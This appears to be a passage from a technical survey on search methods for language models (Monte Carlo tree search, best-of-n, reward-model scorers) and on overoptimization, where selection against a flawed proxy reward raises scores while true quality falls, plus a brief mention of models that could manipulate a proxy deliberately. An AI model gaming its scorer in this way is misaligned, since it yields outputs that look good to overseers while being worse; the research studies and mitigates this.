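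On small crosswords, the program used depth-first search, which follows the most promising option until the model judges one of the remaining clues impossible to fill, and then goes back a step. It got 60% of words right and completed 4 of 20 puzzles, while chain of thought got 15.6% of words right. However, the model sometimes rejected a correct grid because it mistook a rare word, such as "agend", for a misspelling. With this pruning switched off, the search found correct solutions to four puzzles, three of which the ordinary version could not solve within its limit of 100 steps. It still did worse overall, because it wasted steps on grids that could not be completed and its rule for choosing a final grid returned only one of the four solutions.

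### RAP and Monte Carlo tree search

Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, treated reasoning as planning, with states, actions and rewards as in the robot experiments. Their system, RAP, uses one language model with two prompts, one to propose actions and the other to predict the state that follows, so the model also serves as the world model.

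In one example problem, Ali has four $10 bills and six $20 bills, gives half the money to his sister, and spends three fifths of the rest on dinner. An action is a sub-question, such as "How much money does Ali have in total?" The state is the set of values known so far, and answering this sub-question adds $160 to it. Further sub-questions give the $80 left after the gift, the $48 spent on dinner, and the $32 that remains.

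RAP explores sequences of sub-questions with Monte Carlo tree search, which L-MAP also uses for robots. The search builds its tree by repeating four phases.

In selection, the program moves down the tree from the original problem. At each state it chooses the action that scores highest under L-MAP's formula, which adds a bonus for rarely tried actions to the estimated value $Q$. Suppose the program has visited a state ten times and the exploration strength is 1. An action with a value of 0.7 and eight visits scores 0.7 + 0.54 = 1.24. An action with a value of 0.5 and two visits scores 0.5 + 1.07 = 1.57, so the program chooses it.

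When the program reaches a state without branches, it begins expansion: the model writes several possible sub-questions and answers each one, adding new states to the tree. Simulation then continues from a new state to a final answer, taking the sub-question with the best quick score at each step. In back-propagation, the program uses the rewards from the finished path to update the value of every action on it. The search stops after a fixed number of rounds, usually ten or twenty. The team found that returning the single path with the highest reward often worked best.

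For math problems, the reward of a step combines two numbers, both from the language model. One is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when a prompt asks whether the sub-question is useful. The other is consistency. The program has the model answer the sub-question several times and takes the share of the most common answer, so that six identical answers out of ten give 0.6. It combines them as

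$$r=r_1^{\alpha}\,r_2^{1-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. With $\alpha=0.5$, a usefulness of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.6 give 0.73. If either number is near zero, so is the reward.

The value of an action is then

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\max\;\mathrm{avg}(r_t,r_{t+1},\dots,r_l),$$

where the average covers the steps from the current one to the end of a path, and the maximum covers all paths explored from that action. Averaging over steps stops a solution from scoring higher just because it is longer. The maximum makes the search optimistic. If an action led to one path with an average of 0.8 and another with 0.4, RAP values it at 0.8, while the running average in L-MAP would be 0.6. Word problems involve no chance, so using the best path is reasonable as long as the rewards are accurate. Where they contain errors, the maximum favours the path that the model overrated most. Hao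 and colleagues describe $Q$ as an expected future reward, but on these problems it is the reward of the best path found.

On GSM8K, a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters solved 29.4% of problems with one chain of thought and 46.8% with a vote over the answers from ten chains. The tree search method RAP solved 48.6% with ten rounds, and 51.6% with a vote over the answers from different rounds. Most of the gain over a single chain therefore came from taking several samples. The comparison between RAP and voting over chains favours RAP, because a round of RAP needs many more calls to the model than a chain does.

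The gains were much larger on Blocksworld, where the solver rearranges coloured blocks into given stacks. The reward for a move is the log-probability that the model assigns to it plus a score for the number of goal conditions met, with a very large bonus when all of them hold. With twenty rounds of search, RAP solved 64% of tasks that need two to six moves. Chain of thought solved nearly none with the same model and about 48% with GPT-4. RAP had an advantage over chain of thought because its program listed only the legal moves in each position.

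RAP solved 88% of Blocksworld tasks when its reward combined the model's probabilities with the number of goal conditions met, and 91% when the reward also included the model's evaluation of its own moves. It solved 46% with the probabilities alone, 21% with the goal count alone, 14% with the evaluation alone, and 2% with no reward. On math problems, adding the model's probabilities to the reward lowered the accuracy of the ten-round search. RAP thus maximizes the model's confidence on math problems, and a mixture of confidence and progress towards a stated goal on Blocksworld. The measure of progress also depends partly on the model, because the program counts the conditions met in a position that the model predicted.

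### Outside feedback and learned values

LATS, a method from Zhou and colleagues, adds feedback from outside the model to Monte Carlo tree search. In coding tasks, for example, the system runs the model's code and returns the result. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note on what went wrong, which it can use in later attempts. The search maximizes a value that the model estimates using this feedback.

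*SYMPHONY* (Zhu, Tang and Yue, 2026) lists its score alongside those of older methods on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts to answer. LATS answered 71% exactly right, compared with 60% for RAP, 55% for Tree of Thoughts and 34% for chain of thought. Reflexion, which writes notes after failures but does not search a tree, reached 51%. This suggests that a good part of LATS's advantage comes from the notes and feedback.

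Zhu and colleagues also found fault with the usual way of generating branches. A single model, prompted repeatedly, tends to propose the same few ideas, so the tree fills up with near duplicates. Their system draws proposals from several different models and schedules them with an exploration formula like RAP's, which favours models that have done well or had few turns. A model that rates a state reports both a value $Z$ and a confidence $C$, and the program uses

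$$R=Z\,(1-E),\qquad E=-C\ln C-(1-C)\ln(1-C).$$

A value of 0.8 becomes 0.54 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5. Oddly, the formula gives the same reward for a reported confidence of 0.1 as for one of 0.9. Zhu and colleagues report that their method scored higher than strong earlier methods on three kinds of task and needed fewer tree expansions to reach a correct solution.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, guided Monte Carlo tree search with a network trained to estimate the chance of winning from a position. Feng, Wan and colleagues adapted this to text as AlphaZero-like tree search. The language model supplies candidate steps, and a trained value function, instead of a prompt, rates unfinished answers. The verifier that makes a prediction after every token is one such value function. Because it was trained on solutions that the generator completed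 alone, it estimates how often the plain generator would succeed from a given point. A search that maximizes this estimate assumes that the plain model takes over afterwards, just as the Trajectory Transformer's return-to-go assumed that the recorded player would.

The AlphaZero approach also uses the search to train the generator. Engineers collect the best lines of reasoning that the search finds and train the model to produce them directly. Wei and colleagues describe this as turning temporary computation into lasting knowledge in the model's parameters. Each round shifts the base distribution towards high-scoring outputs, much as in Russo's repeated conditioning on success, and the next search starts from the new distribution. The trained model can then produce in a single pass answers that previously required a search.

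Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, compared nine such systems with older search algorithms from artificial intelligence. One of these algorithms, A*, provably finds the shortest route if its estimate of the remaining distance is never too high. A straight-line estimate meets this condition because no road is shorter than a straight line. Sharon found no system that calculates its guiding score from an explicit model of the problem. The scores all come from a learned model or from the language model's own probabilities, so the systems lack this guarantee, as do two newer systems that run A* itself over language-model reasoning. The table uses Sharon's classification of four searches.

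| Search | Score that guides it | Check on the finished output |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts, Game of 24 | The model's rating of the numbers left | Arithmetic |
| Tree of Thoughts, writing | The model's votes | The model's votes |
| RAP, Blocksworld | The model's probabilities and ratings | The goal, compared with a position the model predicted |
| LATS, programming | The model's estimate of value | Tests run on the code |

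Arithmetic checks and tests are reliable, but they come too late to correct the score that guides the search. If that score eliminates the beginning of a good answer, the search never produces that answer for them to check.

### How accurate the scorer has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how much tree search depends on its scorer. The generator was always the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, which wrote database queries for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and short Python programs for GSM8K problems. Reranking picked the highest-scoring of five complete programs. Tree search built a program one line or clause at a time, rating each new piece by having the model complete the program several times and taking the highest score among the completions. Iterative correction had the model revise its program for up to ten rounds.

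The team controlled the scorer's accuracy by giving it the true result and then reversing some of its scores at random, one in ten for an accuracy of 90%. Reranking improved steadily as accuracy rose. Tree search did worse than both other methods at accuracies of 80% and below, but it improved sharply at 90%, where it began to overtake them.

Even occasional scoring mistakes can do a lot of harm when right answers are rare. Suppose one of five drafts is right, the scorer is wrong about each draft 10% of the time, and the program breaks ties at random. The program then picks the right draft about 75% of the time. If only one draft in fifty is right, about five wrong drafts receive a top score by mistake, and the program picks the right one only 18% of the time. Hard problems therefore need the most accurate scorers, because right answers to them are rare, and they are also where search could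 help most. Tree search adds to the problem because it rates many more items and uses the highest score among several completions.

Most real scorers rated a correct program above a wrong one less than 90% of the time. CodeLlama did so 58% of the time on Spider and 49% on Bird, the latter no better than chance. In half of a sample of its mistakes on Bird, it preferred a query that could not run. When the team automatically rejected such programs and showed the scorer the results of running the others, its accuracy rose to 84% on Spider and 80% on Bird. GPT-3.5 with the same help reached about 90% on both. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo reached 94% without any help, but the team considered it too expensive to use inside the search.

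The table gives the share of correct answers with the best practical scorer and with a perfect one.

| Task | One attempt | Reranking | Iterative correction | Tree search | Reranking, perfect scorer | Tree search, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 62.3 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 71.0 | 76.2 |
| Bird | 16.0 | 23.7 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 29.3 |
| GSM8K | 39.4 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 51.0 | 64.1 | 73.0 |

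Chen and colleagues found that, with practical scorers, none of the more elaborate methods gave a statistically significant gain over reranking. Even with a perfect scorer, tree search significantly beat reranking only on Spider. Tree search was also 10 to 20 times slower than the alternatives. On Bird, it took about 270 seconds per question, compared with 16 for reranking. Because it was so slow, its GSM8K figures cover only 100 of the 500 problems.

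They also examined the cases where reranking succeeded and tree search failed. At least half of these failures on each task happened because the scorer rated a wrong program higher, and the rest because the search stopped before it found a right one. When a wrong beginning got a high score, the search hardly explored anything else. In 15 of its 37 failures on Spider, iterative correction had already found the right query but later replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

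The 74% on the Game of 24 came from an easier task, since deciding whether three numbers can still make 24 is easier than judging half a database query, and the game has only three rounds. The 90% threshold comes from one small generator and a handful of drafts, so it is a rough guide for other systems. Its cause is general, though, because rating more candidates gives any scorer more chances to make a mistake. GPT-4 Turbo reached 94% as a scorer on math problems, so some scorers had already passed the threshold by 2024, but the team did not test whether tree search with that scorer would have been worth the extra computation.

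### Search under a budget

Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Cost-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Planning*, repeated the Blocksworld test with models from early 2025 and assigned a cost to every move. For example, picking up a block costs 1 and stacking it costs 3, so two six-move plans can have different total costs, such as 14 and 11. The solver must rearrange the blocks within a budget.

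CATS follows RAP but uses a real simulator instead of having the language model predict the result of each move, so the position is always correct. Its reward for reaching the goal is 100 minus the cost so far. The program also adds the model's rating of each move. It gets this rating by asking for a phrase such as "Very Likely" and converting it to a number, because the companies behind these models do not release the probabilities. CATS comes closest among the language-model systems described here to maximizing an outside reward, since the simulator determines both the position and the cost.

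The table shows the share of tasks solved, by the number of moves in the shortest plan. A tight budget equals the cost of the cheapest possible plan.

| Budget | System | 4 moves | 6 moves | 8 moves | 12 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | GPT-4.1 alone | 14% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Tight | GPT-4.1 with CATS | 91% | 71% | 43% | 6% |
| Tight | DeepSeek-R1 alone | 15% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| None | GPT-4.1 alone | 38% | 40% | 34% | 36% |
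| None | GPT-4.1 with CATS | 96% | 76% | 44% | 4% |
| None | DeepSeek-R1 alone | 97% | 84% | 96% | 95% |

Under a tight budget, the search solved most of the shorter tasks, while the models alone solved almost none beyond four moves. When there was no budget, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, solved 95% of the longest tasks without a search program. GPT-4.1 solved 36% alone but only 4% with the CATS search.

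Zhang and Liu attribute the decline to the search's preference for low-cost plans. When CATS succeeded without a budget, its plans were within about 5% of the lowest possible cost, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-R1's. But relaxing the budget did not help on the longest tasks, where CATS solved 6% under a tight budget and 4% without one, so the search may also have run out of rounds before it reached the goal. These costs cover the moves and leave out computation. The researchers note that CATS needs several model calls for every step and runs more slowly than a model alone. They did not try the search with DeepSeek-R1 as its generator.

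## Experiments on search against a flawed scorer

A search returns whatever its scorer rates highest, so it selects for the scorer's mistakes as well as for quality. As the number of drafts grows, the winner is more often one that the scorer overrates, and true quality can fall while the rating still rises. This is overoptimization, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. OpenAI's verifier experiments on arithmetic problems showed this effect, with accuracy declining beyond about 400 drafts. Those researchers could check every answer, but only people can judge the quality of a summary or a piece of advice, and collecting enough judgments to plot quality against the number of drafts is expensive.

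### A gold reward model in place of people

A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Engineers usually train it on pairs of responses for which people have marked the better one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then selected responses using only a proxy's scores and scored the selected responses with the gold model.

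The responses came from GPT-3 models that had been trained on human examples to follow instructions. The team shifted all scores so that the starting model's average score was 0, and scaled the gold scores so that one unit equaled one standard deviation.

One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 drafts by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, and it was still the best of 1,000. The best of 30,000 was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and a smooth curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

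The design measures the gap between a proxy and the gold model. It leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want, for example when a labeller picks a response that only looks right. It also can't detect a mistake that the proxy and the gold model share.

### How true reward rises and falls

The curves use the distance $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence of the selected outputs from the starting model. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated it with the usual formula, $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. The average gold score $R$ then followed

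$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)$$

for best-of-n, and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

for reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to get higher proxy scores. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the scorer's mistakes pull it back. Both depend on the proxy. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to 1,000 drafts and then tested it up to 60,000, where it predicted the results accurately. The formula for reinforcement learning is infinitely steep at $d=0$, so it cannot hold for very small distances.

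The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope $\alpha-2\beta d$ is zero, at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, true reward peaks at 1 when $d=2$, which is a KL of 4 nats or about 147 drafts. At 60,000 drafts, true reward has fallen to 0.66. A better proxy with half the $\beta$ would double the height of the peak and move it to a KL of 16 nats, or about 24 million drafts. An operator using that proxy would run out of computation long before true reward began to fall.

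The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where its height is $\beta d$. With the invented values $\alpha=0.55$ and $\beta=0.2$, it peaks at a KL of 33 with a height of 1.15.

| KL (nats) | Drafts for this KL | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.01 |
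| 33 | Hundreds of trillions | Out of reach | 1.15 |

Gao and colleagues offer an explanation for each coefficient. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A draft that scores 3 points above average is then expected to be only 1.5 points better, because half of its lead is expected to be noise. Such noise slows the gain in true reward, an effect they connect with $\alpha$, but it cannot make true reward fall. They attribute the fall, and so $\beta$, mainly to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

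Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and the change was smooth enough to predict. More training data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The language model's size mattered less. A language model with 6 billion parameters started from better answers and gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

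### Why reinforcement learning travels further

Best-of-n peaked and then declined at a much smaller KL than reinforcement learning did. Best-of-n stays close to the starting model because it only chooses among responses the model already writes, and its KL grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$. Reinforcement learning changes the model a little at each step and continues from the changed version. In the experiments, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

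Much of that distance may have nothing to do with reward. Suppose a model opens one answer in a thousand with a certain greeting, and training leads it to open every answer that way. This change alone adds $\log 1000\approx6.9$ nats of KL, more than the total for best-of-1,000, yet the quality of the answers may not change. Best-of-n avoids such changes because it raises a given score with close to the least KL possible. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They conclude that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

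Engineers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning to keep the model near its starting point. In this setup, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but left the gold score unchanged. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. This may be because the penalty limits how far the model moves, while the flawed proxy still determines the direction. The team warns that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. Their training algorithm, PPO, limits how much the model can change at each update even without a penalty.

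### How far more comparisons can help

The 2022 experiments gave no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For $M$ comparisons and a KL budget $K$, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

They derived it from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. They proved that no method of using the comparisons can gain more than

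$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit on KL holds because a policy that stays near the starting model cannot concentrate on the rare best responses. The limit on data holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and give no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than the best relevant response among those $2M$, and the largest of $m$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average.

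With $p$ at 1%, 30,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow at most 4.2. The second limit corresponds to a KL of 8.7, or about 16,000 drafts, so searching over more drafts cannot raise it. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in line with $\log(pM)$. This is approximate, because the gain they prove achievable depends on $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$, which allows a smaller budget.

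The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, about a third of them on coding. The team trained ten proxies of each size on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the team recorded the highest average gold score reached with any number of responses.

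For the smallest proxies, a formula based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt M$, and 57.1% for $M$. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ formula explained 98.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxies and 97.2% for the largest, and for both sizes it beat $\log M$ by a statistically significant margin. Replacing best-of-n with exponential tilting gave nearly the same numbers. The team also drew labels at random, so that clearly better responses won more often but not always, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The fits then dropped to about 95% or 96%, and for the smallest proxies $\log M$ did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$.

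The experiments therefore show that returns on data diminish very quickly, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula, because $\log M$ and its square root are hard to tell apart over this range. The fits test only the dependence on $M$. The team used no human labels, trained no policy, and located each peak with the gold model's scores, which an operator would not normally have.

### Hedging against the winner's curse

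Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n to an auction, where the winner has often overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring draft is often one whose score is too high. They proved that, as $n$ grows, average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. The pattern depends on how true quality changes with the proxy's ranking among the worst and best drafts. If quality rises with rank among the worst drafts but falls among the best, average true reward peaks and then declines. If it rises in both groups, more drafts always help. They describe hacking as inevitable, but their theorem implies this only when true quality falls with rank among the drafts the proxy ranks highest.

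Their illustration takes the percentile $u$ that the proxy gives a draft and sets true reward proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$. True reward is highest near the 92nd percentile and zero at the top. On a scale where the best possible draft scores 1, a single draft scores 0.19 on average. The draft the proxy ranks highest averages 0.68 when chosen from 12 or 13 drafts, 0.27 from 100, and 0.03 from 1,000. Beyond 156 drafts, search does worse on average than taking a single draft.

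Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point. It needs a batch of responses with both proxy scores and true scores, which might come from a stronger but slower judge. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

for $n$, where $r_t(u)$ is the true reward at percentile $u$. The left side is the slope of average true reward as $n$ increases, so it is zero at the peak. One batch of scores is enough to evaluate every $n$, and the operator does this calibration once.

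The same idea applies to the temperature of soft best-of-n. The team tested this on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, using a deliberately flawed proxy that agreed with the true score except at the top, where it reversed the order. When the reversal covered the best 5% of drafts, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature got about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n from about 50 drafts onward. The team used the true scores to tune the temperature.

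The team then trained proxies on up to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels reversed, and used them to choose among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When true reward peaked and then fell, tuning the temperature kept it at the peak. When a proxy disagreed with the true reward from the start, the best setting ignored the proxy. Aminian and colleagues found a similar pattern using a small generator, two existing reward models and a language model to judge quality. With the weaker reward model, quality fell at large $n$, and a softer selection rule reduced the drop.

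### Beam search and misplaced confidence

Ordinary beam search over text ranks sequences by the model's own probability, so it has no separate scorer to exploit, but it can still select mistakes. Suppose the model gives the three steps of a correct solution probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. It gives a wrong first step a probability of 0.3, but that step leads to a kind of text rarely seen in training, where the model assigns 0.99 to each of the next two steps. A search that always takes the most likely step follows the right path. A beam search that keeps two sequences compares 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.25 with 0.3 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.29 and returns the wrong solution. The wider search does worse because it finds the path on which the model is overconfident. This resembles the optimism of planners in environments with chance, but here the error lies in the model's probabilities.

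Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Optimism Correction*, analyse this by treating the model's logits, the raw numbers that it converts into probabilities, as estimates of future reward. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the logit of token $a$ after text $s$, and $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. The log-probability of a token is then $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. If reward comes only at the end and the estimates are consistent from step to step, $Q$ at one token equals $V$ at the next position. The terms in the sum cancel, leaving

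$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)=Q(s_T,a_T)-V(s_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability. All candidates share the same question $s_0$, so beam search ranks them by the estimate at their latest token. An inflated estimate in a poorly trained region therefore wins directly.

The derivation depends on a contestable interpretation. Adding the same constant to all the logits at one position does not change any of the probabilities, so next-token training cannot determine the values of $V$ required for the argument. The example of the overconfident path does not rely on this step.

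Zhang and colleagues add a term to the training loss that raises $V$ on experts' worked solutions. The term's effect on each logit is proportional to that token's probability, so a token at 90% gets nine times the push of one at 10%. The model becomes more confident along the demonstrated solutions, which makes it harder for wrong paths to overtake them. The researchers report significant improvements for beam search on three sets of math problems, using models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The method needs no reward model and no extra computation during the search.

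### Scorers that rate unfinished answers

Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues, and Khalaf and colleagues all selected among complete answers. Tree search also scores partial answers, so a reward model trained on finished ones has to rate text unlike its training data. Gao and colleagues attribute falling true reward to this condition. Selection also builds up faster in tree search, because the shifts away from the sequence model's distribution at each step add up. Ten steps with five candidates each can produce a shift of 8.1 nats, which reranking needs about 9,000 complete drafts to match.

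A scorer can also discard partial answers that would have led to the right one. If it keeps the right partial answer 95% of the time at each of ten steps, the search keeps the right answer about 60% of the time. At 90% per step, that falls to about 35%. In the language-model experiments described earlier, scorers often preferred a wrong program, and the crossword solver rejected correct grids. These experiments show how step-level scorers fail, but unlike the gold-model experiments, they did not measure how true quality changed with selection strength. Gao and colleagues listed beam search among the methods still to examine.

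### Ensembles and the other remedies compared

One reward model may not share another's flaws. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. The first takes the average. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, which lowers the score when the models disagree.

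Suppose one draft gets 6 from all five proxies, while another gets 12 from one and 5 from the rest. Averaging picks the second draft, 6.4 to 6, because of a single high score. The worst-case rule uses each draft's lowest score and picks the first, 6 to 5. Uncertainty weighting also picks the first, since subtracting 0.5 times the variance from the mean leaves it at 6 and lowers the second to about 2.5.

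The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, but used open models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. Human labellers often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons, so the team also ran a version with 25% of the labels reversed. At 12,500 drafts, the ensembles beat the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization under best-of-n, while plain averaging still overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

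In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules alone only reduced overoptimization, but adding a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) eliminated it without notably lowering performance. With a single proxy, eliminating it took a penalty twenty times larger, and the final true reward was significantly lower. This agrees with the 2022 finding that a penalty alone acts like early stopping, and suggests that the penalty becomes more useful once the scorer is more reliable.

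| Remedy | Compared with | Measured effect | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best number of drafts (HedgeTune) | Best-of-n with too many drafts | Avoids the fall, but cannot exceed the peak | Some true scores |
| Tuned soft best-of-n | Best-of-n, proxy reversed on the top 5% | About 10% more true reward from about 50 drafts on | Some true scores |
| Five-proxy ensemble, clean labels | Average single proxy at 12,500 drafts | Up to about 30% more | Training and running five proxies |
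| Five-proxy ensemble, noisy labels | Average single proxy at 12,500 drafts | Up to about 75% more | Training and running five proxies |
| KL penalty with one proxy | Reinforcement learning without a penalty | No better true reward at a given KL | A suitable penalty weight |

Ensembles have the largest measured gain, but the percentages have different baselines. By 12,500 drafts, a single proxy trained on noisy labels may already be well past its peak, so the gain would be smaller against an operator who had stopped earlier. Stopping early is easy, but finding the right point takes some access to true scores. An ensemble does not need that access and can raise the peak. It does not protect against a mistake that all five proxies share, which could well happen when they start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same labels.

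### What limits the harm

The number of drafts is the only limit on best-of-n that holds however bad the scorer is. This limit protects well against outputs that are rare in the base distribution but poorly against common faults.

The base distribution also affects how far a scorer can be trusted, because a scorer may be accurate on the model's ordinary outputs and badly wrong on rare ones. If its mean squared error over the model's output distribution is $\varepsilon$, its error on an output of probability $P$ can be as large as $\sqrt{\varepsilon/P}$. For example, if scores run from 0 to 1 and the root-mean-square error is 0.01, the error on an output that appears once in 10,000 attempts can be as large as 1. A search with five drafts will almost never produce that output, but one with 10,000 drafts probably will. Aminian and colleagues' bound on how far best-of-n falls short of the best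 answer also grows with the scorer's error and with the rarity of the top-scoring answers.

Once the search is large, its outcome depends mainly on the scorer. More comparisons improve the scorer slowly, since the achievable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Larger scorers and ensembles postpone the decline in true quality. Under best-of-n, cautious ensembles postponed it beyond 12,500 drafts, the most that Coste and colleagues could test. Reinforcement learning and stepwise selection reach the point where the scorer matters most with far less computation than reranking, because neither depends on the starting model to write a rare answer in full.

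All of these results describe average quality under scorers whose errors are accidental. Gao and colleagues did not expect any of their models to be able to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

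## Evidence from released systems and from inside trained models

In the experiments described so far, researchers set the number of candidates and could inspect the scorer. Companies that sell language models also use search, but they publish much less about it. Sometimes a separate program samples many outputs from a model and picks one, and outsiders usually learn of this from a note under a benchmark score. Since late 2024, developers have also trained models to try several approaches within a single output, without a separate program.

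### The o3 preview

The most detailed count of samples from a large company's model comes from a test on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the figures below.

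| | 6 samples per puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 semi-private puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens, semi-private set | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per semi-private puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

Taking about 170 times as many samples raised the score on the semi-private puzzles by 11.8 points. Both settings used roughly 56,000 tokens per sample, calculated by dividing total tokens by the number of puzzles and samples, so the extra computation went into more attempts of about the same length. The gain from taking six samples instead of one is unknown because ARC Prize gave no score for a single sample. OpenAI had trained this preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles.

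ARC Prize did not report how the system chose its final answer from the samples. If it returned one of them, whether by vote or by a scorer, the earlier limit for best-of-n applies, and no answer became more than 1,024 times as likely as in a single sample. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, speculated that o3 searched over lines of reasoning in a way similar to AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search, presumably guided by an evaluator model. He pointed to the tens of millions of tokens used on one puzzle, but independent sampling would explain that number equally well, since 1,024 samples of 56,000 tokens come to 57 million.

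OpenAI never released this system to the public. In April 2025 it released a different model under the name o3 and indicated that this model did not offer the preview's level of computation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium on the same kind of puzzle. Several things had changed, including the training data, so the drop from 75.7% does not measure the effect of search.

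### Learned scorers in o1 and Claude 4

Results for o1, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, show more clearly how much explicit search adds. *Reasoning & test-time compute*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. GPT-4o, which does not write out long reasoning, scored about 12%. With a single answer, o1 scored 74%. A vote among 64 answers raised its score to 83%, and reranking 1,000 answers to pick the best raised it to 93%. Most of the gain over GPT-4o therefore came with a single answer, and explicit search added another 19 points.

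Anthropic published a similar comparison in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model solves by changing the code. According to the appendix of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), the "high compute" scores came from drawing several attempts in parallel, discarding those that broke the tests already visible in the project, and using an internal scoring model to pick one of the rest. This search raised Opus 4 from 72.5% to 79.4% and Sonnet 4 from 72.7% to 80.2%, repairing roughly a quarter of each model's failures.

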